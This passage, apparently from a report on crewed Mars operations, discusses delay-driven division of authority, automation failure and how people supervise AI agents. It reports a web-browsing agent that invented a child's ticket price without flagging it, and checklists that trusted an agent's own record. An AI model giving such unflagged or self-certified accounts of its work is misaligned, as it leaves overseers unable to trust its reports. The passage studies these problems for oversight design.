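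Some actions both gather information and alter the vehicle. In 2015, restarting the computer changed the station but also supplied important evidence that the alarm was false. The design takes the cautious approach of treating a restart as an alteration, so some of the most informative tests must wait for a person. Gathering information can also do harm. A robot could bump into a damaged pipe while looking at it, so somebody has to check each permitted action for side effects.

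The prototype's language models were small enough to run on a desktop computer without a link to Earth. Lopez-Francos and colleagues have shown that the parts work together, but they have not shown that crews diagnose faults better with them. They plan to test the design with missing, delayed and contradictory evidence, which will be a much harder trial than a scenario in which all the evidence agrees.

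### Correcting the plan before the rover moves

When a language model writes a plan and other software carries it out, people can correct the plan without changing the model. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory did this for the Perseverance rover's two AI-planned drives in December 2025. The model was Anthropic's Claude.

According to NASA, the model worked from orbital photographs and data on the slope of the ground. It identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then laid out a continuous path. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the engineers first gave the model information from their years of driving the rover. The model built the route from ten-metre segments, reviewed and revised its draft, and wrote the result in the programming language the rover's planners use.

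The engineers checked the commands in simulation and also reviewed the route themselves, using ground-level images that Claude had not seen. These images gave a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor, so the engineers divided that part of the route into smaller segments. Sand can trap a rover permanently, as it did the earlier rover Spirit in 2009.

To make this correction, they only had to understand the route, which was in a form they already used every day. They knew nothing about the model's weights or why it had placed a waypoint where it did, and they could have changed a colleague's route in the same way.

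Anthropic reports that the engineers expect this method to halve their route-planning time. The company has an interest in the result, and two drives are too few to show how often the model would choose a bad route. The rover's own navigation software also protected it between waypoints. *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the rover was covering nearly all of its distance without direct human steering, and NASA was testing an AI tool to prepare its routes.

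A crew on Mars could review a rover's route in the same way and send the rover off without waiting for Earth. They would need a good simulator at the base and someone with time to use it. Their approval would cover only the route they had checked. If the model may change the route during the drive, any new route has to stay within limits that the rover's own software enforces, or the rover has to stop and wait for another review.

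## Who decides when Earth is minutes away?

A crew at Mars can approve a rover's route without waiting for Earth, but either the crew or controllers on Earth could make many other decisions. The controllers can help with a hazard only if they learn of it, choose a response and have it carried out before the harm occurs.

### When help from Earth arrives in time

For an intervention from Earth to work, five steps must together take less than the time to effect, T:

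t_detect + t_down + t_decide + t_up + t_act < T

The steps are detecting the problem aboard, sending the data to Earth, deciding what to do, sending the answer back, and acting on it. If the one-way delay is d in both directions, Earth can help only when:

d < (T − t_detect − t_decide − t_act) / 2

The first example is a fast leak through a hole two centimetres wide in a cabin of 100 cubic metres. Air escapes into a vacuum at about 200 cubic metres a second for each square metre of hole, so the pressure halves in about 18 minutes. We assume that the crew must seal off the cabin by then, and that detection takes one minute, the decision five and the sealing three.

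Water quality changes more slowly. Frank, Iverson and colleagues report in *Demonstrating Autonomous Mission Operations Onboard the International Space Station* that one analysis of the station's drinking water takes about three hours, and that the crew do one or two a week. A slow rise in organic carbon could therefore go unnoticed for a week. We assume here that the water becomes unsafe after three weeks, that engineers need two days to choose a remedy, and that the crew need a day to apply it.

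| Step | Leak, Moon | Leak, Mars | Water, Moon | Water, Mars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 1 min | 1 min | 7 days 3 h | 7 days 3 h |
| Send data | 5 s | 20 min | 5 s | 20 min |
| Decide | 5 min | 5 min | 2 days | 2 days |
| Send answer | 5 s | 20 min | 5 s | 20 min |
| Act | 3 min | 3 min | 1 day | 1 day |
| Total | 9 min 10 s | 49 min | 10 days 3 h | 10 days 3 h 40 min |
| Time to effect | 18 min | 18 min | 21 days | 21 days |

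With these figures, Earth could help with the leak only if the one-way delay were below four and a half minutes. Mars is sometimes that close. But on the trajectories that McBrayer, Chai and Judd computed, the delay was at least 15 minutes whenever a crew was at Mars, so the decision to seal the cabin has to be made on board.

For the water, the delay accounts for about 0.3% of the total time. Testing twice a week would save far more time than a faster radio link could. But the Sun sometimes comes between Earth and Mars and blocks all contact for nearly two weeks, as Parisi and colleagues point out. If the blackout began just as the bad result came in, the total would rise to about 24 days, which is too long. So a Mars crew must be able to make even this slow decision themselves when they can't reach Earth.

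Meeting the condition doesn't mean Earth should decide. Controllers could handle the leak at the Moon with nine minutes to spare, but a crew member beside the hatch has no reason to wait for them.

### Which decisions move first

To find out which jobs a delay would take away from Mission Control, Parisi, Panontin and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions*, went back to real anomalies and worked out what would have happened with a slower link. Their estimates use the round-trip delay:

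- At about three seconds, piloting and other tasks that need continuous feel go to the crew.
- At five to ten seconds, controllers start to lose the ability to catch a crew member's slip before it matters.
- At one to five minutes, the crew must make some urgent decisions alone.
- At about ten minutes, the whole immediate response to a fault probably has to move aboard.

The later thresholds are rough because no crew has flown with a delay of more than about three seconds. The second is the least obvious because the delay is only a few seconds. On Apollo 16, controllers watching by video saw loose straps on an astronaut's tool harness and told his crewmate to secure them before they snagged. With several more seconds of delay each way, such a warning might come too late to prevent damage.

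The failure of a space station cooling loop in December 2013 shows how much work would move from the ground to the crew at Mars. About 30 alarms sounded. One flight controller restarted the pump while others worked out which equipment to switch off, and the crew at first carried on with their normal day. In a replay of the failure with a one-way delay of 20 minutes, two of the four crew members restart the pump, one working and one checking, while the other two decide what to shut down. The crew then have to test the faulty valve themselves. The real investigation took 12 days, with four shifts working around the clock, and ended in a spacewalk. Parisi and colleagues expect the ground to keep the planning and analysis, which seems right because the crew would handle the first two hours, but four people could not also staff the next 12 days.

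### Commands based on old information

A late command can be useless or harmful because it relies on old information. When the command reaches the spacecraft, that information is as old as the two signal delays plus the time people took to decide. In an example for Mars from a set of NASA slides, the data takes 20 minutes to reach Earth, people work on the problem for 15, and the reply takes another 20, for a total of 55 minutes. In that time, the pressure in the leaking cabin would have halved three times.

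Suppose controllers see a tank overfilling and order the software to open a drain valve. Half an hour earlier, a crew member had stopped the inflow and taken the drain pipe apart to clean it. The order was right according to the controllers' delayed data, but opening the valve now sprays water into the cabin. This is why Parisi and colleagues expect that controllers would not send commands "in the blind" to a vehicle in trouble.

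One remedy for the delay is to predict the vehicle's state at the time a command will arrive, and *Space AI* (2025), a survey of the field, describes interfaces that do this. It also recommends sending goals and constraints instead of detailed commands, so that onboard software can fit them to local conditions. Prediction works well for a rover on a known route or a battery with a steady load, but badly for a vehicle with an unexplained fault or one where four people are making changes.

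A more dependable method is to attach conditions to the command, such as opening the drain only if the tank is more than 90% full, the pipe is connected and nobody is working on it. The software checks these conditions when the command arrives. Someone on Earth still has to think of the right conditions, and the software needs information about whether the pipe is connected, so crew members again need to record manual work.

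### Delays of up to five minutes in a habitat

NASA tested how crews and flight controllers cope with communication delays in May and June 2012, in a mock deep-space habitat in Houston. *Autonomous Mission Operations*, by Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues, describes the tests. There were four crews of four, each led by an astronaut who had flown in space, and eight flight controllers supported them. Each two-hour run included the same 12 activities, such as filling a water tank and inspecting the hull with a camera. Some runs added equipment failures or a medical emergency.

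The one-way delays were 1.2 or 5 seconds, 50 seconds, and 300 seconds. Each crew first worked much as station crews do, with voice calls and procedures in static documents. The crews later repeated their runs with text messages, electronic procedures that controllers could follow step by step, and software that diagnosed faults and recommended a response. The team left the shortest delays out of its analysis because it could not separate their effect from the effect of training.

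| Measure | 50 seconds | 300 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Crew workload with ordinary tools (1 is lowest, 10 highest) | 3.25 | 4.1 |
| Crew workload with the new tools | Close to 3.25 or above | Flat or slightly lower |
| Activities completed | Most | About one fewer on average |

On this scale, anything above 3 means the workload needs reducing. Both crews and controllers also found coordination harder with a 300-second delay, and easier with the new tools. Before the ground's confirmation arrived, one crew member had finished the procedure the software recommended. With the software, the crew could in effect make the decision to proceed themselves, although nobody had changed the chain of command.

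The tools helped the controllers less. Their workload still rose with the delay, partly because they now had text windows and procedure displays to watch as well as the voice channels.

Practice may explain some of the crews' improvement, since every crew used the new tools second, but it does not easily explain why the benefit was greatest at the longer delay. The delay's small effect on completed activities probably understates the effect on a real mission. The habitat's systems were simple, and Frank and colleagues think that participants tried harder when the delay hindered them. A crew dealing with a real, complicated failure would be less able to do that.

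A more recent result looks much worse. *Mars Mission Communication Delays and Impact on Mission Controller Performance* (2025) reports that in a 21-day simulated mission with a one-way delay of 20 minutes, controllers completed all of their real-time tasks but only 16.7% of the delayed ones. The study was exploratory. It also measured controllers, whose work depends on answers from the crew, whereas most of the 2012 activities were manual jobs that a crew could do themselves. The two results are compatible if delay mainly harms work that needs a conversation.

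Researchers know little about the delays that matter most. Parisi and colleagues reviewed 22 papers in 2024 and found only one with a delay in the range expected for the coming lunar missions, and it was about air traffic control. Four papers studied problem-solving with a Mars-like delay, but all four used five minutes rather than 22. However, slides from NASA (2022) cite a finding that crews performed about the same with a delay of 300 seconds or more as with no contact at all. If that holds generally, increasing the delay from five minutes to 22 changes little for an urgent fault.

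### Seven months aboard the station

The next experiment tested the software in orbit. For seven months, station crews took over work on two systems that controllers normally manage, the water analyser and a set of 23 laptops. They used the software on 22 occasions. After each water analysis, they judged whether the machine had worked properly and, if not, what to do. Each week they also recommended which analyses and maintenance to schedule.

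The crews judged the analyser's performance correctly in 14 of 15 cases, but it had worked normally in 11 of them. They recognised the problem in three of the other four.

The software's record was similar. Its fault-finding program detected every fault and raised no false alarms, but it diagnosed only two of the four faults correctly. In one of the two it got wrong, the cause was a bad container of buffer solution, which the designers had not anticipated. The program suggested a problem with the water sample, and the crew agreed with its advice to look for leaks. In the other, the whole cabin was too hot, but the program had no access to the cabin temperature and diagnosed a problem with the analyser's chiller.

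These errors bear on who should be in charge. The crew and software together were good at noticing that something was wrong, scoring 14 out of 15, but they were weaker at finding a cause that nobody had programmed into the software. Engineers on Earth supplied the right answers, and could have done so just as well even if their messages had taken 20 minutes to arrive.

The trial was a limited test of crew autonomy, though Frank and colleagues call it complete. The crews spent at most ten minutes a week on the two systems, which produced 183 of the station's roughly 170,000 data items. The crews' schedules were recommendations, which controllers compared with their own. The trial is therefore better evidence that a crew can do such work than that a crew can govern itself.

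NASA has since moved larger jobs in the same direction. Frank (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes software that starts up a rack of station experiments after a single operator action. It issues 59 commands and monitors 236 readings, work that otherwise occupies three flight controllers. Controllers ran the software first and astronauts later, but controllers still decided when to run it. Planning has begun to move too. Marquez (2022), in *Promoting Astronaut Autonomy in Human Spaceflight Missions*, describes Playbook, a tool that lets astronauts make their own schedules, which NASA has tried aboard the station.

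### Astronauts in orbit, robots on the ground

People could control robots on Mars from Earth, from a nearby base or from a ship in orbit. European and German experiments have tested control from orbit, using the International Space Station in place of the ship. The operator's distance from the robot largely determines what kind of control she can have.

Direct control by feel needs the shortest delay. In the Kontur-2 experiments of 2015 to 2017, cosmonauts on the station moved robots in Germany with a joystick that pushed back when the robot touched something. The link had a delay of under 30 milliseconds but worked for only eight minutes at a time, while the station was in direct view. *Continued Advances in Supervised Autonomy User Interface Design for METERON SUPVIS Justin*, by Schmaus, Leidner and colleagues, states that such control needs a steady link with a delay below about one second.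 People on Earth therefore can't control a robot on Mars this way, or even one on the Moon.

At the other extreme, an astronaut in a 2009 Canadian experiment wrote a whole sequence of commands, sent it to a rover as a file and waited. He could not intervene after sending it. He completed six sequences in three hours.

SUPVIS Justin, run by DLR with ESA, took a middle course. The robot, Rollin' Justin, is a humanoid that worked in a mock Martian solar farm in Germany. Its software stores what it knows by object, so the entry for a solar panel includes the ways a robot can inspect or clean one. A command went through these steps:

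1. The robot identified the objects around it and their condition.
2. Its software worked out which actions were possible at that moment.
3. The astronaut's tablet offered those actions, and the astronaut chose one.
4. The robot planned the movements and carried them out. If its first plan was physically impossible, it looked for another.

Three astronauts used the system in August 2017 and only had to choose the right command for the robot. They also succeeded in situations they had not trained for before their flight. In a second session in March 2018, a fourth astronaut, Scott Tingle, had to set some of the commands' details himself during maintenance that included cleaning a panel. This gave him more control over how the robot did a job, without requiring him to steer its arms.

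The menu offers only objects the software recognises and actions it supports. The later experiments, called Surface Avatar, therefore let astronauts switch to direct control. ESA's *Controlling a robot team from space* describes the 2024 session, in which Tracy Dyson and Jeanette Epps collected rock samples using a rover, Justin and a small four-legged robot called Bert. They switched between driving the robots directly and delegating tasks to them, and at times ran more than one robot at once, which DLR's *Surface Avatar* calls a possible world first.

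Jonny Kim's session in July 2025 added a fourth robot, ESA's Spot. He told Spot to find sample containers and bring them to a transfer station, then had Justin take them to a lander. DLR reports that he could start on something else while the two robots worked. In the second task, the rover carried Bert to a cave, where Bert developed a staged leg fault. According to Marchand, Kim retrained Bert's walking program from orbit, and the robot learned to walk with a limp.

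That last step went further than choosing from a menu or taking the controls, because it changed the controller itself during the session. The laboratory was a good place to try this, since a fall there does little damage. A crew would want more testing before retraining any system that controlled their air supply.

These demonstrations show that an astronaut can delegate a task to a robot, watch it and take over when it goes wrong, using a link like the one from a ship in Mars orbit, though they do not show how often delegation fails or how much time it saves compared with driving the robot directly. The team had also planned Bert's fault, so someone had presumably thought about how to recover from it.

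### Dividing the authority

Korsmeyer, in *Human/Automation Trade Methodology for the Moon, Mars and Beyond*, proposes assigning each decision by two things: what it concerns, such as life support or the crew's schedule, and when in the mission somebody has to make it. This is more useful than asking whether the crew or Earth is in charge in general. Four arrangements cover most cases:

| Arrangement | Where it fits | Main danger |
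|---|---|---|
| The agent acts, and people can reverse it | Harm within seconds or a few minutes | A bad sensor triggers the action |
| The crew decide and tell Earth | Harm within minutes or hours | Too few people, or a gap in their knowledge |
| Earth proposes, and the crew accept or refuse | Repairs and new plans over days | A tired crew approves without reading |
| Earth decides, and the crew or agent carries it out | Long-term choices, and equipment with nobody aboard | The situation has changed |

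The same fault can pass through several of these. During the 2015 ammonia alarm, the first response took minutes and the diagnosis took most of a day.

NASA's rules give control to both the crew and remote operators, who are usually on Earth. Requirement 5.3.3 of HEOMD-003, as Bayt describes it, applies the three conditions in the crew-control rule to remote control as well, because the crew will at times be asleep, busy or in another vehicle. Neither rule specifies whose command prevails if both groups send one.

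### When the crew and Earth send conflicting changes

The simplest rule, that the latest command wins, is a bad one at Mars. Suppose the one-way delay is 20 minutes:

- At 12:00 the ship reports that a water processor is running slowly.
- At 12:10 the crew switch it to standby, because they have smelled something burning.
- At 12:20 the noon report reaches Earth.
- At 12:35 controllers order the processor to run faster.
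- At 12:55 the order arrives.

Earth's order to restart the machine is the newer command, but it is based on older information. Software that always follows the latest command would restart a machine that may be on fire.

Under a better rule, each command from Earth would carry the time of the data it was based on, which is 12:00 in this example. When the command arrived, the software would check whether anyone had changed the processor since then. Because the crew changed it at 12:10, the software would hold the command and show it to the crew with the controllers' reasons. Databases use a similar check to stop one person from overwriting another's edit.

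So the crew should normally prevail, even though they can be wrong. Controllers may have just learned, for example, that a certain pump fails dangerously after 5,000 hours, which the crew could not tell by looking at it. Controllers should mark their order as urgent and include the reason, and the crew should have to answer it. If the crew cannot answer, for example because carbon dioxide has built up and nobody responds to repeated alarms, orders from Earth should take effect without their approval, subject to the usual safety checks.

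When two orders conflict, the agent can report the conflict and keep the equipment in whichever state is safer until somebody decides. It should not settle the dispute by choosing the order that suits its plan.

### When nobody answers

Under requirement 5.2.10 of HEOMD-003, any spacecraft function whose loss would be catastrophic must be able to operate without contact with Earth. NASA aims to extend this to every contingency and abort, though each programme decides how far to go.

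An exception is that control of hazards that are slow to take effect may not need to be independent of Earth if another crewed spacecraft is available to bring the crew home safely. This makes sense at the Moon, which is a few days away, but would help much less at Mars. In the mission plan that Dorais and colleagues used, the journey home took 110 days, so a crew whose water would become unsafe in three weeks could not get home in time.

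An agent that operates independently of Earth can still consult the crew, but it needs instructions for when they are asleep, ill or outside. The time condition can supply these. The agent estimates how long remains before harm occurs. While that is longer than a message's round trip to Earth plus the time needed to decide and act, the agent can consult both Earth and the crew. Once less time remains, only the crew can help. If they do not answer, the agent waits until it has just enough time left to act safely, and then acts.

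What the agent may do then should depend on whether people can undo it, as it should when nobody answers a request for consent. The agent should take an irreversible step only if people approved that response in advance for that kind of emergency. Even closing a hatch against a leak needs care, because somebody may be on the leaking side.

A spacecraft has to operate without human help for longest when no crew is aboard. NASA's plans for Gateway, a proposed station near the Moon, called for it to run uncrewed for up to 21 days without contact. Frank describes a related test in which software ran an empty simulated habitat, monitoring 208 readings and making a new plan every five minutes. The software could respond to 159 kinds of fault, but people had defined all of them beforehand.

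### Should the slow decisions stay on Earth?

Fast decisions have to be made aboard the spacecraft, so the disagreement is about who should make slow ones, such as when to replace a worn pump or whether to cut the water ration.

The case for leaving slow decisions to Mission Control is strong. A 40-minute delay makes almost no difference when a decision takes two days. Engineers on Earth have manufacturing records, test equipment and enough people to work in shifts, and the response to the 2013 cooling failure needed all three. The station trial also supports relying on Earth, because the onboard software failed when problems had causes that its designers had left out. Leaving slow decisions to Earth also gives the crew more time for those that must be made quickly.

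A self-governing crew also has advantages. Its members know what happened in the last hour, bear the consequences of their decisions, don't have to reconcile two sets of orders, and get practice making decisions. If controllers make every slow decision for a year, the crew may be poorly prepared when the Sun blocks the link for two weeks. At the HI-SEAS habitat in Hawaii, simulated Mars crews have lived under nearly full autonomy with a 20-minute communication delay. HI-SEAS's *Mission Operational Autonomy* predicts that real crews will have less autonomy than this but more than crews on the closely supervised station, depending on the stage of the mission.

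Onboard AI could weaken the case for letting Earth decide. In *Human Factors Experiment Design Process*, Ulusoy, Reisman and Kaufman (2024) expect agents, possibly built on language models, to take over Mission Control's role of guiding repairs and solving problems. If the onboard AI had most of the engineers' knowledge, the crew would need their advice less often. But people on Earth would also have AI, probably newer and with far more computing power, and they could test its advice on duplicate hardware before sending it.

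For a first Mars mission, it is probably best for Earth to prepare the slow decisions and for the crew to have the right to refuse them. The crew should also make some of these decisions themselves from the start, while Earth can still check their work. They could begin with the water schedule, since they can correct a mistake in one week's plan the following week.

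## What must operators know before they step in?

A crew with the right to refuse Earth's advice or stop an agent can use that right well only if they understand what the agent is doing. That understanding gets harder to maintain as agents improve. Suppose four people take turns supervising an agent on an 879-day mission. If it fails once a month, each of them deals with about seven failures and stays in practice. If it fails once a year, there will be only two or three failures, and some of the crew may never see one. They also have less reason to watch the agent, because they will almost never find a problem.

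A better agent can make the crew safer even if its supervisor gets out of practice. If the agent fails a tenth as often, and each failure does three times as much harm because the supervisor is out of practice, total harm still falls by 70%. The crew is worse off only if each failure does more than ten times as much harm. That could happen if an unpractised supervisor loses the air supply in a failure where a practised one would have lost only an afternoon's work.

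Supervisors need what engineers call situation awareness. *Human-Agent Teams for Extended Control Operations in Space*, by Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues, uses researcher Mica Endsley's three-part definition: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen soon. A supervisor of an agent must therefore know what the agent is doing, why, and what it will do next.

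### Five steps of an intervention

Suppose a cooling pump is wearing out. The agent in charge keeps the cabin at the right temperature by running the pump faster, so its success conceals the fault. A crew member who wants to prevent a breakdown has to get through five steps:

| Step | In the pump example | Information she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The pump runs 15% faster than last month for the same flow | Trends over weeks, and an alert when they leave the expected range |
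| Diagnose | The cause could be a worn bearing, a clogged filter or a false speed reading | What the agent changed and why, and readings that do not depend on the agent |
| Choose a change | She could start the spare pump, clean the filter or reduce the heat load | What she is able to change, and how long she has |
| Predict side effects | The spare pump uses more power, so the planner may switch something else off | Which machines share the power and cooling, and how the agent will respond |
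| Confirm the result | The flow holds steady at normal speed | An independent measurement, and when to expect it |

Noticing is of limited use without diagnosis, as the operators of Deep Space 1 found when the planner's unfamiliar but harmless search alarmed them.

A crew today would lack much of the information in the table. McTigue and colleagues point out that experts on the ground often use data that astronauts aboard cannot see, and that astronauts learn to follow the ground's procedures exactly. A Mars crew would need better displays and different training.

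Operators would also need a record of old workarounds. During the 1997 life support test, engineers at Johnson Space Center found that a flow controller had its signals reversed, so that 1 meant no flow. They adjusted the control software instead of reinstalling the device, which saved money. But anyone who later took manual control without knowing this could have shut off the flow they meant to start.

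### How people perform when the automation fails

The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. In *Development, Testing, and Validation of a Model-Based Tool to Predict Operator Responses*, Sebok, Wickens and Sargent used it to build a tool for NASA that predicts how astronauts would cope with a sudden failure. Each experiment compared different degrees of automation. The stages of a task are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation is higher if the automation does more of the work at one stage or takes on a later stage.

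The analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by how people did. It then measured how well the two rankings agreed, from +1 for perfect agreement to −1 for exact reversal. The averages were:

| Measure | Correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 |
| Performance when it fails and a person takes over | −0.34 |
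| Workload that people report | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |

More automation generally helped while it worked and hurt when it failed. The contrast was greatest in six experiments that compared automation that analyses information with automation that chooses the action. In these, the figures were +0.68 when the automation worked and −0.90 when it failed, although the second comes from very few experiments. A likely reason is that people who still have to choose the action must keep thinking about the state of the system.

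These correlations measure how consistent the pattern is, not how large the losses are, so a correlation of −0.34 could reflect anything from a ten-second delay to the loss of the ship. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that such results can predict performance in complex workplaces, because complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. Most of the experiments used laboratory tasks, and all but four used students as participants.

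Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014) ran an experiment closer to spaceflight. Their 36 participants moved a simulated robot arm with automation that recommended camera views and helped to control the arm's path. As the automation took on later stages, people performed better and reported less work. In some runs, the path control or the hazard-avoidance software failed, and the participants with the most help then performed much worse. This experiment seems to be one of the 18 in the meta-analysis, so it illustrates the pattern without independently confirming it.

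Li and colleagues recommend a medium stage of automation, which gives adequate help in routine work and limits the damage from a failure. But the meta-analysis found no degree of automation that gave people the benefits without some of the drawbacks. A designer therefore has to judge how often the automation will fail and how bad a slow recovery would be. Full automation is probably worth the risk for a camera on a rover, but it may not be for an arm carrying an astronaut.

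A failure does more harm if nothing draws attention to it. Operators can see that something is wrong if a display goes blank when its sensor breaks, but not if it keeps showing a plausible number. Sebok and colleagues therefore give silent failures an extra penalty in their model. In related research, they found that operators tended to follow wrong guidance if it looked plausible.

### Keeping part-time supervisors informed

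The engineers who supervised life support software at Johnson Space Center had other work to do, often in their own offices. They needed to hear about important events without having to watch a screen all day. Schreckenghost and colleagues gave each person a separate program, called an ARIEL agent, that filtered the news from the control software. It took account of four things:

- whether the event concerned that person's role;
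- how long the news could wait;
- whether it was important enough to interrupt her;
- whether she was available.

They also recommended that alerts become more urgent if the situation worsens, and that they go to a backup if the first person cannot respond. The backup is needed for cases like the dead pager battery in 2004.

An engineer who comes back after several hours needs to know what happened while she was away. Some software grouped related events, such as everything to do with one loss of communication, into a single record. She could read a summary first and open the details if she needed them. This is much quicker than searching a log in which the same fault appears as dozens of separate messages.

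Some problems develop too slowly to count as events. For the last stage of the water plant, the software recorded daily how full the filter beds were, how much power the unit used, and when organic carbon was high. If a bed is 40% full and fills by another 2% of its capacity each day, the crew have 30 days to prepare a replacement. If the rate rises to 3%, they have 20 days and should also find out why it rose.

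Interpreting such trends was the hard part, because the same rise in power might come from a worn pump, a colder room or a heavier load, and the parts of the plant affected one another. The control software also represented the plant in ways that did not always match how people thought about it, so somebody had to translate. The Johnson work is valuable because it involved real equipment over long periods, unlike most experiments on automation. But it did not compare how well supervisors understood the plant with and without the alerts and summaries.

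### Explaining what a distant spacecraft did

An agent's decisions are harder to reconstruct if it acted on information that people have not yet received. Castano, Vaquero and colleagues (2021), in *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, studied this problem at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, using an imaginary spacecraft at Neptune, about four hours away by radio. Its operators would send it goals in order of priority, and its software would decide which ones to attempt.

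Six people, two of them from the research team, spent three days planning observations of Neptune's moon Triton and then working out what the spacecraft had done. A facilitator operated mock-ups of the software for them. They planned to photograph a newly discovered plume only if it was still there. The plume was still there, but the researchers staged a camera reset, and the spacecraft had time for only the less important of its two older targets.

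Before sending the goals, the team could look at predictions based on 10,000 simulated outcomes. On an ordinary mission, they would have argued about which observations to include, but here they had to argue about odds. When one scientist agreed to add an observation, the predicted chance of getting their own fell from almost 100% to 70%. The team learned only from later, more detailed predictions that there was a 2% chance of getting all three observations. One scientist remarked that a team could spend a month arguing over which one to give up before finding this out. Castano and colleagues concluded that people should see detailed predictions earlier.

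Operators also used the predictions afterwards, comparing them with the data that came back. Where the data had gaps, the closest prediction suggested which plan the spacecraft had followed. The participants generally completed their tasks, but the study did not measure how accurate their reconstructions were, so it is better evidence of what operators want to see than of how well they would perform.

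An agent's silence can be hard to interpret too. If its software reports no plume, there may be no plume, or somebody may have set the detector's threshold too high. Suppose that each pass has a 30% chance of a plume, that a working detector catches 80% of plumes and gives no false alarms, and that there is a 5% chance that the detector catches nothing at all. A working detector is silent on 76% of passes, so after n silent passes:

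P(broken) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.76ⁿ)

After one pass the chance that the detector is broken is 6.5%, and after ten it is 45%. A leak alarm on a crewed ship is different because leaks are rare. If a leak has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening on any day, then 1,000 silent days raise the chance that the alarm is broken only from 5% to 5.4%. The crew would learn almost nothing by waiting, so they have to test the alarm.

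The Neptune team could rank their goals because they had first worked out what they wanted, which can take a long time. Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, interviewed ten people who had operated NASA's Mars rovers. The operators' intentions took shape gradually as scientists and engineers negotiated, and some operators acted largely as translators between the two groups. An agent that receives only the final list of goals lacks the reasons behind it, and a crew member who has to change the list a month later will lack them too unless somebody wrote them down.

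### Help with diagnosing a fault

Daphne-AT is a software assistant, developed at Texas A&M University, that helps astronauts detect, diagnose and fix faults. *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT* (Josan, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes a test with 12 people with science or engineering backgrounds, whose average age was about 25. Under time pressure, each person faced five simulated life support faults with the assistant and five without it.

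With Daphne-AT, they resolved an average of 4.1 faults, compared with 2.7 without it, and their workload fell from 66.0 to 45.5 on a standard questionnaire. Both improvements are large for such a small experiment and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002).

It is less clear that people understood the situation better. Their ratings of their own situation awareness rose from 4.41 to 5.19, just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.052). In the later journal article by Josan, Dutta and Abbott (2024), the total did not change significantly, but two of its parts, understanding and the demand on attention, improved. People can also rate their awareness highly when they are wrong about the situation.

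Selva (2022), in *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions*, planned further tests of whether the assistant should explain itself and whether it should take the initiative. The group has since published the first test in *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025). Thirty people each used an assistant with high, medium or low accuracy, once with explanations and once without. With explanations, people did better, trusted the assistant more, and reported more confidence and situation awareness.

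The assistant's accuracy affected how well people did and how confident they were, but had no significant effect on how much they trusted it. That is worrying, because a supervisor ought to trust an unreliable agent less. However, each person saw only one level of accuracy, so they had nothing to compare it with. The groups were also small, so the study could have missed a moderate difference in trust.

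These experiments show that an assistant can help beginners with a fault they have just encountered. Each person took part in only two sessions, so the experiments cannot show whether people who use an assistant for two years could still diagnose a fault without it.

### People overseeing today's agents

People on Earth now have a similar job supervising software agents that browse the web and write code. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people check the work of an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

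In the first study, participants had a full record of the agent's steps, with summaries and screenshots, but found it long and tiresome to read. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six cases, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one. Only three people noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

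The second study compared three shorter displays. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, people recognised 39% of wrong answers. With a written summary linked to evidence, they recognised 52%. With a checklist of the answer's requirements, shown with the agent's assumptions, they recognised 65%. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But the participants' comments suggest that the flowchart did badly because reasonable-looking steps often led them to accept a wrong answer.

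The third study built the checklist into the full record and compared it with the record alone. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong. The counts in the first two rows below follow from the published percentages and averages:

| | Record alone | Record with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
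| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People using the checklist were faster and more confident, but they caught no more errors. The time saving could be due to chance, and the rise in confidence is barely distinguishable from chance. Part of the problem may have been that the checklist gave a requirement a green tick whenever the agent recorded meeting it, even if the record was wrong. On a spacecraft, a tick beside "valve closed" should come from a sensor on the valve, not from the agent's record of having sent the command.

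In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers who used coding agents at work. Most rarely watched an agent while it ran. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a task taking unusually long, and several treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done. Two said that correcting an agent partway through worked poorly, and one of them preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

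A crew can't restart an oxygen supply so casually. The developers could also review the finished work before anyone used it, so it was reasonable for them not to watch. Their experience dates from mid-2025, and agents have improved a great deal since and may now be easier to redirect. But better agents could worsen another problem. Some developers struggled to make even a small change, such as a different font size, in code that an agent had written, because they weren't familiar with it. A crew that lets an agent write its own procedures could have the same trouble adjusting a valve.

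### What a long mission adds

All these people were rested, or at least free to go home and sleep, but astronauts often aren't. *Effects of Fatigue on Simulated Space Telerobotics Performance, A Preliminary Study Analysis* (Galvan, 2012) notes that station crews have to operate robots despite short sleep, abrupt schedule changes and long sessions. Gore describes a potential worst case for a long mission, in which tired astronauts who have had little to do must immediately diagnose a sudden automation failure.

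Sebok and colleagues estimate from earlier experiments that people perform 35% below normal just after waking. About half of the loss is gone after 15 minutes and all of it after 30. The loss is larger if the person was already short of sleep or wakes from deep sleep. In the earlier example of a cabin leak, the pressure halved in 18 minutes, so a crew woken by the alarm would have to complete their whole response before they had fully recovered. They need a short procedure that they know by heart, or software that seals the leak for them.

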